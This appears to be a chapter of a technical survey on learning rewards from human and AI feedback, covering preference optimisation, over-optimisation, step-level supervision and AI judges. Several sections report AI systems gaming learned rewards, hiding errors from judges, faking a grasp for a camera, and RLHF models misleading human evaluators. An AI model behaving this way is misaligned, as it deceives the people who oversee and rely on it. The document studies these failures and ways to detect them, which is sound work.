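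Some developers also do without a separate reward model. In direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, the reward for an answer y is

r(y) = β log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a copy from before this stage, and β is a constant. Putting this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula turns the comparisons into a direct training target for the language model. This is simpler and needs less computing. But in its basic form, the model learns only from the answers that people compared, while a separate reward model can go on to score any number of new ones.

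### Saving labels with other data

An agent produces far more behaviour than people can label, and several methods try to learn from the unlabelled part. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues tried a standard technique for learning from unlabelled images and saw little improvement. They suspected this was because two frames can look almost the same but deserve very different rewards.

Later methods make stronger assumptions about the unlabelled data. In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2024) record 50,000 steps of random behaviour and give each step the lowest possible reward. The reward model trains on these steps before anyone answers a question, so people don't have to spend time teaching it that random behaviour is bad. They added this pre-training to four comparison methods on nine simulated tasks. Performance improved significantly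 in 23 of the 36 combinations of method and task, and worsened significantly in none.

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2023), in *Exploiting Unlabeled Data for Feedback Efficient Human Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, assume nearly the opposite, that people would like any attempt they haven't judged. That may be reasonable for an agent that is already improving, but not for an untrained one. They also train the reward model to represent two situations as similar if the agent can get from one to the other in a few steps. On a four-legged walking task, with at most 1,000 simulated labels, their agent scored about 980, compared with about 400 for PEBBLE. They tested the method on only two tasks, both with a simulated judge.

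Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from only ten labelled pairs, which a program labelled in their benchmark tests. A network already trained on large collections of videos places similar clips close together, and the software matches each unlabelled clip to the labelled ones it most resembles. Suppose there is one labelled pair, and clip A's match is 80% with the winner and 20% with the loser, while clip B's is the reverse. The score in favour of A is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the score is far enough from 0, the software adds the pair to the training data. It scored 10,000 or 50,000 pairs, depending on the benchmark, and the resulting agents outperformed those trained by earlier methods with equally few labels.

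If an engineer can write a rough reward, the reward model only has to learn a correction to it. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a test where five volunteers made 400 comparisons between clips of a simulated robot opening a window. The agent learned faster and succeeded more often than with PEBBLE. However, the volunteers also saw each clip's total reward as a guide, so the test doesn't measure how well the method works when people judge by eye alone.

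Evidence from real people is scarce for all these methods. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 studies of learning from comparisons, and only 41% of those with human participants included non-experts. Their own experiment had 16 participants, three of them from outside computer science. Agents that had first trained on random behaviour did significantly better than those that hadn't, with 40 comparisons for swinging up a pendulum and 48 for balancing a pole on a cart. The researchers chose these easy tasks because they need few labels.

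Each session in that experiment lasted 1 to 1.5 hours but involved fewer than 100 comparisons. At 4 seconds each, those take about six minutes, so participants probably spent most of the session waiting for the agent to train. Reducing the number of comparisons further would therefore save almost no human time. Letting people do something else between batches, or having them judge several agents in turn, would save more.

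## Detecting when the agent exploits the learned reward

In the Atari experiments of 2017, people saw less than 1% of the steps that the reward model scored, so some of its scores were bound to be too high. Errors in both directions would largely cancel out if the agent's behaviour stayed the same, but training makes highly scored behaviour more common, whether or not it deserves the score. People have often never judged the overrated behaviour, since a few labels would have corrected its score. The reward model's score then keeps rising while true quality falls, which is called over-optimisation.

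An error in the learned reward does harm when it ranks some behaviour above a better one and the agent can produce more of that behaviour. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example of a harmless error, in which the reward model adds the same constant to every answer's reward. The highest-scoring answer is still the best one, so the agent can't exploit the error.

### Early labels and frozen reward models

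Christiano and colleagues tested what happens when a simulated judge makes all its comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it played endless rallies that repeated the same moves. The agent was maximising a reward model that had captured only part of the goal, probably because a beginner loses many points and wins very few.

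Ibarz and colleagues also tested reward models trained on much better data. For each game, they froze the reward model from their most successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Each model had learned from 6,800 labels spread over a whole run, so the new agent should have had an easier task than the original. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the predicted reward rose steeply while the game score collapsed.

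The original agents could also find loopholes, but once an agent used one often, it appeared in the next clips and the judge marked it down. When labels arrived throughout training, Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops in the score, especially if the labels contained errors. They found lasting exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. A reward model that worked well for one agent may therefore be unsafe to reuse for another, even on the same task.

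### How true quality rises and falls

Tracing this decline precisely takes many judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project instead of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, then optimised language models against the smaller models' scores. They treated the large model's score as the true quality of an answer.

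To measure how far a trained model π had moved from its starting version π₀, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = E[log(π(y) / π₀(y))],

where the average is over answers y that the trained model writes. If its answers are typically 20 times as probable as they were at the start, KL is log 20, or about 3. With d = √KL, the gain in true quality followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

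reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Best-of-n involves no further training. The language model writes n answers, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In both formulas, α describes the initial gain and β the later decline. The next table uses made-up values for α and β.

| Method | Early | At the peak | Too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n (α = 0.8, β = 0.2) | 0.60 at KL 1 (n = 6) | 0.80 at KL 4 (n = 150) | 0.60 at KL 9 (n = 22,000) |
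| Reinforcement learning (α = 0.3, β = 0.1) | 0.57 at KL 9 | 0.74 at KL 55 | 0.44 at KL 225 |

In this example, picking the best of 22,000 answers is no better than picking the best of 6. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Random noise in the reward model can explain why true quality rises more slowly than the score, but not why it falls. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus independent noise, both follow a bell curve, and the noise has a third of the variance of the quality. Answers that score 4 above average are then 3 better than average, on average, and answers that score 8 above are 6 better, so a higher score still predicts a better answer. For quality to fall as the score rises, the link between them has to weaken as the agent's behaviour moves away from the labelled examples.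 For example, if longer answers were always better in the labelled data, the reward model may keep giving them higher scores even where length no longer helps.

With fewer than about 2,000 labelled comparisons, reward models of every size predicted the labels barely better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons gave higher true quality and less over-optimisation. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones didn't.

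Direct preference optimisation and similar methods have the same problem, even though they need no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods well. Correcting for answer length didn't stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

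Newer models still over-optimise, but not in every case. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known flaws in a language model that served as the judge. The judge added 0.5 to its score for certain words, a certain format, a blessing or self-praise. The model in training, Qwen3-4B, learned to exploit the flaw in six of eight experiments. Training with an unaltered judge raised Qwen3-4B's score on a set of medical questions from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. In the two experiments without exploitation, the model may have produced the rewarded feature too rarely to learn that it raised the judge's score.

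### Checking the score against people

The most direct check is to compare the reward model's scores with fresh human judgements of the current agent. Accuracy on a fixed set of old comparisons can't replace this, because those comparisons show old behaviour.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) shows that a more accurate judge does not always train a better writer. The paper compared models that judge short stories, some of which reasoned before giving a verdict and some of which gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test at every size, but the verdict-only judges trained better writers in seven of eight comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. But accuracy was also misleading within the training of a single reasoning judge, where a version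 with 79.2% accuracy trained a better writer than a later version with 82.3%.

To check for exploitation, the trainer asks people to compare the agent's latest behaviour with that of a saved earlier version in the same situations, without telling them which is which. The trainer then uses the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the reward model's scores for the same pairs into a predicted win rate for the latest version. Suppose the prediction is 80%, but people prefer the latest version in only 55 of 100 pairs. The 25-point gap is larger than the margin of error, which is about 10 percentage points either way, so the agent's score has risen by more than its behaviour has improved.

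If a person takes 4 seconds to compare a pair of game clips, a check of 100 comparisons takes about 7 minutes, and ten checks take just over an hour. If comparing a pair of language model answers takes a minute, ten checks take about 17 hours. The judgements can also be used afterwards as training labels.

How often to check for exploitation depends on how quickly it spreads. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, it began between the 68th and 478th training updates. In nearly all cases, the exploited feature then became at least 40% more common within 100 updates. A check every few hundred updates could miss the whole change. Exploitation started earlier when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers, so it makes sense to watch such features most closely.

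Checking for some warning signs takes almost no human time. Software can count words, citations or repeated phrases and alert the trainer when a count rises along with the reward. In one of Raychev and colleagues' experiments, 94% of the stories one model wrote began with the same line. A larger model standing in for human readers had rated these stories highly, but a person reading ten of them would notice the repetition.

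A small set of questions with known answers can also reveal the problem early, as *Better Call Reward* (2026) shows for a model trained on legal reasoning. The table gives its results at three early points in a training run of 476 updates.

| Update | Training reward | Correct answers out of 84 | Logged drift (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 42 | 0.0009 |
| 30 | −0.342 | 37 | 0.0020 |
| 45 | −0.088 | 28 | 0.0073 |

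The decline was visible within the first tenth of the run. By the end, on a larger set of 320 questions, 141 of the model's answers had changed from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. Its answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

When the reward and human judgements diverge, the trainer can return to the last version that people liked, which can avoid a large loss of quality. In one run with a reasoning judge, Raychev and colleagues' writer reached a rating of 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, the higher-rated version would win about 85% of comparisons with the final one. Further training against the same reward model is unlikely to help, but a brief dip in quality doesn't prove that it won't. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites an analysis in which true quality can fall at first and recover later, depending on the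 reward model's errors.

### Limiting drift and combining reward models

The usual precaution with language models is to penalise drift from the starting version. The reward for an answer y becomes

r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where β is now the strength of the penalty. This takes no human time, but it is a weaker protection than it seems. Gao and colleagues found that true quality depended only on how far the model had drifted, with or without a penalty. The penalty worked like stopping the training early, although they warned that this result might depend on their settings.

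A strict limit can also prevent real improvement. Raychev and colleagues tried five penalty strengths, and the weakest gave the best stories according to their reference model, with a peak rating of 1,122 compared with 357 for the strongest. The legal model's accuracy, by contrast, fell while the logged drift was still tiny. A trainer can't know the right limit in advance, and needs human judgements at several levels of drift to find it.

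Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived how the limit should depend on the number of labels. In their simplified model, the gain in true quality is at most

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the permitted KL and M is the number of comparisons. σ measures how much answers vary in quality, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Raising K beyond roughly log(pM) brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. Collecting a hundred times as many comparisons would raise this limit by only log 100, or about 4.6.

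They tested the formula with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. True quality at the peak grew with √log M, as predicted, and the trend persisted when random noise changed a third of the labels. However, they tested only best-of-n, which selects among answers a model has already written. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect, so the formula can't give numerical predictions for a reinforcement learning run.

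Another precaution is to train several reward models and average their scores, as Christiano and colleagues did with three, so that an error only one model makes counts for less. This needs more computing but no more labels. All the models can still score a kind of behaviour wrongly if none of the labels cover it.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) found little benefit from averaging small reward models from successive rounds of labelling, compared with using only the latest. With reward models about twice as large, averaging helped more, and so did using the lowest score any of the models gave. At that size, both methods came close to the best method tested, which was to train a single reward model on all the labels.

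### Labelling the new behaviour

New labels collected during training correct the reward model where the agent is exploiting it. This doesn't necessarily take more labels than collecting them all at the start, but people have to be available throughout the run.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of splitting training into k equal stretches and using a new reward model for each. If the total distance d stays the same, the gain in true quality increases by β · d · log k. In the reinforcement learning example from the table, four stretches would raise the peak of 0.74 to about 1.76. The researchers assumed that α and β stay the same in every stretch, and expected the formula to fail when the stretches become very short.

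Wolf and colleagues ran four such rounds with small language models. In each round, a larger reward model compared pairs of the latest answers to 1,000 instructions. After the first round, true quality fell below its starting level once KL passed about 200. By the fourth round, true quality stayed above its starting level even at high KL. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. A little over-optimisation remained no matter how they combined the data and models.

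With human judges, each round of 1,000 comparisons would take about 17 hours at one minute per comparison and cost $1,300 at the earlier price of $1.30 each. A trainer might therefore budget for three rounds and pay for a fourth only if new checks still show a gap.

In these experiments, reward models trained on the labels from all rounds did better than those trained on only the latest labels. Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, kept only their latest 3,000 comparisons. The best choice may depend on how much the agent's behaviour changes during training.

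Restarting the language model from its original version in each round also helped. A model that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from over-optimisation, even with a better reward model, partly because its answers had become less varied. Restarting repeats some computation but takes no extra human time.

### When the judges are wrong

All these checks treat the human judgement as correct. Gao and colleagues point out that labels can also differ from what people want, which their experiments don't capture. They mention OpenAI's early work on comparisons, in which a robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand learned to move between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. The reward model predicted the judges' choices well, and more labels from the same camera would have reinforced the mistake. OpenAI solved the problem by adding visual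 cues that helped the judges estimate depth.

Quick human judgements of new behaviour disagree with the reward model's scores if the model is at fault. If the judges are at fault, only a more careful inspection reveals the problem, because their quick judgements agree with the scores. Adding judges helps with careless mistakes. When three people each make independent mistakes on 10% of pairs, their majority is wrong on 2.8%. But if all three see the hand from the same angle, they are likely to make the same mistake.

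Christiano's example of a copied picture shows how an agent can fool even a very capable judge. An agent that has copied a picture has information about how it made the picture that the judge lacks. If the judge always knew at least as much as the agent about whether an action is good, the agent's best guess at the judge's rating would also be its best guess at the action's true quality, so it would gain nothing by aiming at the rating instead.

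Christiano proposes showing the judge how the agent produced its action. This is easy if the agent looked up a picture while drawing, since the software can record which one, but much harder if the agent memorised the picture during training. One could also train the agent to point out similarities between its work and existing pictures, but its incentives would conflict, because a helpful explanation can lower its rating. Imitation learning has the same problem. Copies would be as hard for a discriminator to recognise as for a person, and showing the discriminator how a picture was made would reveal whether the agent or the expert made it.

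Lang, Emmons and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied judges who see only part of what happened. They assumed that judges form sensible beliefs about the rest and prefer whatever they believe went better. Even so, training can favour the behaviour that looks best over the behaviour that is best. Lang and colleagues proved that when this happens, the agent makes its work look better than it is, wastes effort on making good work visible, or does both.

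Suppose an agent tries to install a program and succeeds 60% of the time. The judge reads only the log and believes an installation with no error message has a 90% chance of having worked. A success is worth 1 point. The agent can also print a long confirmation after each success, which proves the program works but takes reading time worth 0.05 points.

| What the agent does | Average true value | Average value to the judge |
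|---|---|---|
| Shows error messages | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Hides error messages | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Shows errors and prints long confirmations | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Training on the judge's ratings teaches the agent to hide errors. If it can't hide them, the agent learns to print long confirmations instead, which make the user slightly worse off. More labels make the reward model predict the judge's values more accurately, which strengthens both effects. A full log would prevent the agent from hiding errors.

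The same paper also considers an algorithm that is given information about what the judges could see and what they would infer from it. It can sometimes work out the true reward from the same labels. In other cases, different rewards would lead to identical judgements, so the algorithm could not tell them apart however many labels it had. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, make a preliminary proposal to use large pretrained models to represent what judges believe.

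In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models trained with imperfect rewards fool real people. They trained models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs, and gave people a few minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. People approved more answers after the models were trained, but the answers were no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by 24 percentage points for questions and 18 for programs.

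Wen and colleagues tested whether optimisation of any kind makes wrong answers more convincing by training models on true correctness instead. The models became more accurate, and people's approval of wrong answers rose much less. On the question task, people often found the explanations unconvincing, so they tended to answer that they were unsure. On the programming task, people became more confident, and their confidence matched the programs' correctness better. These results suggest that the imperfect reward was the main cause of the more convincing wrong answers, but they offer no direct remedy for tasks where only people can judge correctness.

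The time limit is a more serious reason to be cautious about generalising the result. People with an hour per answer might have caught many of the errors. But paid labellers often work under time pressure too, so the experiment is relevant to how companies collect judgements.

Trainers can measure this effect on their own judges by mixing in answers they know to be correct or wrong. If the judges see 100 wrong answers before training and 100 after, a rise of 18 points in the share they approve is larger than chance would normally produce. The judges also need to see correct answers, or they would soon learn to reject everything. If half the answers are correct and each takes 5 minutes to judge, the two tests together take about 33 hours. When the correct answers aren't known, an expert has to establish them first, with more time and information than the ordinary judges have.

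## Scoring reasoning steps, and letting machines score

A long answer can convince a hurried judge even when one of its steps is wrong. Someone who checks the steps one at a time is more likely to find the mistake. Researchers use "process supervision" to mean feedback on each intermediate step of reasoning, and "outcome supervision" to mean feedback on only the final result. Process supervision requires much of the same human work as scoring every action, but OpenAI once paid people to do it on a large scale.

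### 800,000 human labels

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people score solutions to problems from MATH, a hard mathematics dataset. A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions with one step per line. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution. They marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made none, and negative otherwise. They stopped at the first negative step, so the task took about as much work as judging a whole solution without an answer key, where a labeller also has to look for the first mistake.

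Before starting the main work, each labeller had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. The team included more test questions during the work and removed labellers whose quality fell too far.

At first, labellers compared several alternatives for every step and could write their own, but they spent a lot of time on long, repetitive solutions. The team then switched to having them label complete solutions. In each of ten rounds, the current reward model scored many solutions, and people labelled the highest-scoring ones that had a wrong final answer, because the model must have overrated at least one step in each. In a simulated test, labels on solutions selected in a similar way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on randomly chosen ones.

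The team collected 1,085,590 labels and kept about 800,000 of them, covering 75,000 solutions. At 10 seconds per label, labelling the full set would take about 3,000 hours, or one and a half working years for one person. At the median hourly rate of $90 for mathematics, that comes to $271,000.

The reward model trained on these labels estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the probabilities to score the solution. Ten steps at 99% each give a score of 0.90. If one step drops to 20%, the score falls to 0.18.

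Lightman and colleagues used these scores to pick the best of many solutions to each problem, not to train GPT-4. The pick was correct for 78.2% of the 500 MATH problems they had held back. On 234 questions from recent exams, it was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 61.3% for a majority vote and 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers, even though that model had learned from about ten times as many solutions.

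Less than two years later, a model with only 7 billion parameters surpassed these scores, solving 87.1% of MATH problems by majority vote over eight answers (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*). The comparison between the two kinds of feedback is still informative, but the two reward models had learned from different solutions. Lightman's team therefore ran a more controlled test, in which the large reward model, instead of people, labelled identical solutions for smaller models. Step labels did best at every dataset size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Labels on whole solutions did worst when they came from checking the final answer, because that check also passes solutions that get the right answer by wrong reasoning.

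An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues found that feedback on steps and feedback on outcomes led to similar error rates on grade-school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues think this was because that study used far fewer step labels. In their own data, a small number of step labels was about as useful as a large number of outcome labels.

### Finishing the solution many times

When a program can check the final answer, outcome labels cost almost nothing. Math-Shepherd, a method from late 2023, turns them into step labels:

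1. A language model writes a solution.
2. The software cuts it off after each step and has a model finish it several times from there.
3. The software checks the final answers. The share of correct ones becomes the step's score.

Suppose the question is what a shirt cost before a 20% discount, if it now costs $40. The correct answer is $50. Here are possible results with 8 completions per step:

| Step | Correct completions | Label |
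|---|---|---|
| The sale price is 80% of the original price | 7 of 8 | Correct |
| So the original price is 40 × 1.2 = 48 dollars | 2 of 8 | Correct |
| The shirt originally cost 48 dollars | 0 of 8 | Wrong |

The labels follow a common rule that a step is correct if at least one completion from it reaches the right answer. The mistake is in the second step, but two completions corrected it and reached the right answer, so the rule places the error in the third step instead.

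A stricter rule would catch this mistake but reject more good steps. On a hard problem, a model might finish correctly only 10% of the time even from a good step. The chance that all 8 completions fail is then 0.9⁸, or 43%. Zhang and colleagues tried a range of thresholds, and the lenient rule worked best.

Both errors arise because the completions estimate V, the chance of success from this point on, which depends on how good the model is at finishing as well as on correctness.

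A ten-step solution needs 80 completions. If each has 300 tokens and a million tokens cost $1, labelling the solution costs about 2.4 cents. A person who takes 10 seconds per step and earns $50 an hour would cost $1.39. The software can save more by starting in the middle and halving the range each time until it finds the first wrong step. Ten steps then take at most four checks, or 32 completions. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes this method, which a system called OmegaPRM introduced. Even so, *SCAN* (2025) names computing cost and noisy labels as the two main problems with completions.

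### Human labels against machine labels

A language model can also read the solution and mark each step as a person would. Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, compared both methods with the human labels from OpenAI. They trained the same kind of reward model on each set of labels and gave each trained model two tests. In the first, the model picked the best of eight answers to each question. In the second, ProcessBench, it had to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there was none. A model gets a high ProcessBench score only if it does well on both flawed and correct solutions.

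| Source of step labels | Training samples | Correct picks from eight answers | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Completions (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A 72-billion-parameter model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Human labels were clearly the best for finding mistakes, even though they had less than a third as many samples as Qwen's own data. They covered only MATH problems but also worked best on two sets of harder competition problems. Completions did better on the easiest set.

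The differences in the first test are small, and none of the four reward models beat a majority vote, which scored 66.2%. That test also counts only the final answer, so it penalizes a reward model for rejecting a solution that reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning. On such solutions, the model trained on human labels found the wrong step in 38.2% of cases, compared with 3.8% for the model trained on Math-Shepherd's data. Someone who cares about the reasoning should therefore test a reward model on steps that people have checked.

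Zhang and colleagues got much better machine labels by combining the two methods. They kept a solution only if the completions and the judge agreed on where the first mistake was. This removed about 60% of the data, but a reward model trained on the rest was about as good as one trained on all the judge's labels. Their released model of the same size used this filter and scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, well above the model trained on human labels.

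By 2026, training a good step judge no longer required step labels. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to reason about a solution, mark each step, and then give a verdict on whether the final answer was correct. They rewarded the model only for getting that verdict right. Training on 3,200 labelled solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 79 without special training. The model trained on human labels had scored 56.5, but it started from an older and weaker base model.

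This works because checking the steps helps the model judge the result. Fan and colleagues put a lower limit on how much its written reasoning must reveal about the steps:

information about steps ≥ U − E − L.

U, E and L are all measured in bits. U is the uncertainty about the result before the model reasons, E is the uncertainty that corresponds to the model's error rate, and L is the uncertainty about the result that remains once we know which steps are correct. If U is 1 bit, a 5% error rate makes E 0.29. In mathematics, correct steps nearly guarantee a correct result, so L might be 0.1, and the limit is about 0.6 bits. If an agent's success depends heavily on things other than correct steps, L might be 0.6, and the limit falls to about 0.1.

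The results on agent tasks were weaker. The same model found the first mistake in 49.1% of attempts at tasks such as searching for information and using tools, up from 43.7% before training. People who want feedback on each step of such work can't yet rely on this kind of judge alone.

### When results are enough

Before deciding who should label the steps, a trainer can ask whether the agent needs step labels. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, studied an agent that learns from n recorded attempts by an earlier policy, each with only a total reward between 0 and 1. Their method fits a reward to each step so that the sums match the recorded totals, then uses an ordinary algorithm to train the agent on these rewards.

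They proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted rewards predict the true performance J(π) of any policy π to within

c · H^(3/2) · √(C · log(m / δ) / n).

Here c is a constant and m is the number of reward functions the method chooses from. C, the coverage condition, measures how much more often π takes any action in any situation than the earlier policy did, in the worst case. If C is moderate, learning from results is no harder than learning from step rewards, except for factors that grow as a power of the horizon H.

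A lock with 20 switches illustrates why coverage matters. Each switch has two positions, one of them correct, and the earlier policy set every switch at random. A policy that opens the lock makes each correct choice twice as often as the earlier policy did, so C is 2. But it produces the full correct sequence about a million times as often, because random choices succeed once in 2²⁰ attempts. The theorem uses the ratio for single choices, whereas earlier arguments for step labels relied on the assumption that the ratio for full sequences was the one that counted.

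The theorem also assumes that the total is a sum of step rewards. The next table shows roughly how many random attempts it takes to work out the correct positions under three kinds of feedback.

| Feedback after each attempt | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| Which switches are correct | 1 |
| How many switches are correct | About 20 |
| Whether the lock opened | About 1 million |

The second row fits the theorem's assumptions. In the third row, success depends on all the switches at once. One could still write the reward as a sum by giving all of it at the last switch, but then the situation would have to include whether all the earlier switches were correct. Random attempts almost never reach the last switch with the others correct, so C would rise from 2 to about a million.

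Ren and Xie (2026) prove in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that if rewards add up across steps, learning from labels on results requires about H times as many attempts as learning from labels on steps, which is compatible with the 2025 theorem. They also prove that if every step has to succeed, any method that learns from recorded attempts may need about 2^H of them, even with C no higher than 2. Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, finds a smaller gap for reasoning in which no step is redundant, a factor of about H / log H, which is also within the powers of H that the theorem allows.

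Mathematical reasoning resembles the lock, since one wrong step can spoil a solution. But language models don't choose their steps at random. If a model gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time, 12% of its solutions are completely correct, and it can learn a lot from results alone. If it gets each of 1,000 steps right 99% of the time, only about one solution in 23,000 is completely correct. So the need for step feedback depends on how often the agent already succeeds, and even a capable agent may need it on long tasks.

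Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, reaches a similar conclusion from a different model, which also covers factory lines. A good early step may lead to a bad result and a bad one to a good result, because later steps partly hide the difference. If at most a share η of the evidence survives each later step, judging step t from results takes at least about

n = 1 / (Δ² · η^(H−t))

attempts, where Δ² measures how different the situations are right after a good and a bad step. With η = 0.9 and Δ² = 0.1, a million results can show whether a step was good up to about 110 steps before the end. With η = 0.7, they reach back only 32 steps. Emadi notes that coverage worsens exponentially with the horizon in this setting, so the 2025 theorem offers no useful guarantee there.

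The same paper suggests a compromise. If evidence fades at a constant rate, evenly spaced checks are best. With the first set of numbers, a person could check a 300-step attempt after steps 100 and 200 and at the end, instead of scoring all 300 steps. However, η is hard to estimate for a real agent.

These findings mostly concern recorded attempts. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent choose what to try and found that scoring only the outcome is often still enough. But they also constructed a two-step task that is easy with step rewards, yet with outcome scores alone requires a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the complexity of the reward. Outcome scores may therefore not be enough even when a task is short.

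Trainers who turn results into step rewards should reward progress. Jia and colleagues proved that the advantage of any policy works as a step reward, whereas Q, the expected total after an action, can teach the wrong behaviour. In the five-square corridor, the coin-flipping agent's Q is 3/4 for stepping right from the middle and 1 for the next step into the goal, so walking to the goal earns 1.75. Stepping back to the middle instead has a Q of 1/2, so two laps between these squares earn 2.5, more than finishing does. With advantages, each lap earns 1/4 − 1/4 = 0, and walking to the goal earns 1/2. Likewise, the second step in the shirt problem should get 2/8 − 7/8 = −5/8, not +2/8.

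### Letting software check

For some tasks, a program can check whether the work is correct without a learned judge, by comparing an answer with a key, running tests on code, or verifying a formal proof. *VeriGate* (2026) describes rewards from such checks as reliable and hard to exploit if the checker is trustworthy, but they don't show which steps helped. Learned scores for each step do show this, but they can be biased, and a model in training can exploit them.

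Recent work tries to check individual steps exactly. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) builds reasoning from program-like operations with declared input and output types. Software can then check every step against these types without labels. This catches an operation that returns a word where the next one needs a number, but a wrong number can still pass.

*LeanPRM* (2026) trains a verifier that reads proofs written in ordinary language. The step labels come from Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. This removes the need for human annotators, but the verifier is still a learned model that can make mistakes. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes another method, PRIME, which derives step scores from outcome labels and keeps updating its reward model on the latest attempts. The updates address the problem with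 frozen reward models seen in the Atari experiments.

Even an exact checker tests only what somebody wrote down. A program can pass ten tests and fail on an eleventh input that nobody thought of. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but a person still has to check that the formal statement matches what they wanted to prove.

### AI judges for whole answers

No program can check whether a summary is clear or a reply is tactful. For such work, many developers replace human comparisons with AI feedback. A language model reads instructions and two answers, then gives the probability that each is better. The order of the answers tends to affect the result, so developers usually run the comparison again with the order reversed and average the two results.

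In 2023, Lee, Phatale and colleagues estimated that a label from a model cost about 6 cents, less than a tenth of their estimate for a human comparison. The price has since fallen to about a cent, so a model can make 20,000 comparisons for about $200, compared with $26,000 for people to make them.

Lee and colleagues' best AI judge agreed with people on 78% of pairs of summaries, roughly as often as people agree with each other on that task. When they trained a model on AI labels, people preferred its summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time. For a model trained on human labels, the figure was 73%. For everyday tasks like this, it is hard to justify having people supply all the labels when theirs cost a hundred times as much.

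An agreement rate doesn't show what kind of mistakes an AI judge makes. If the judge consistently prefers long answers, the trained model will write longer ones, however many labels it learns from. People have consistent biases too, but a project with many labellers mixes people with different biases, while an AI judge applies the same bias to every label.

In the Qwen comparison, the reward model trained on the AI judge's labels recognised 95.4% of correct solutions to the hardest problems, but it found the mistake in only 22.3% of the flawed ones. The judge itself found the mistake in 36.6%. A trainer who checked only the result for correct solutions would overrate the labels.

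### Where machine judges fall short

Newer models are much better at finding mistakes in mathematics, but that skill doesn't carry over to every kind of judgement. "TASTE" (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Across 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the best model may have done little better than guessing. "GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE..." (Sarah Wang, November 2026) reported that two newer models scored near chance and a third below it.

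Research proposals have no answer key, and their value may become clear only years later. A model can practise mathematics against a checker millions of times, but its training on proposals depends on the few judgements that experts have made. Experts don't always agree, so even a very good judge could not match every expert judgement. Still, a trainer who used these models as judges to reward research proposals would mostly be rewarding noise.

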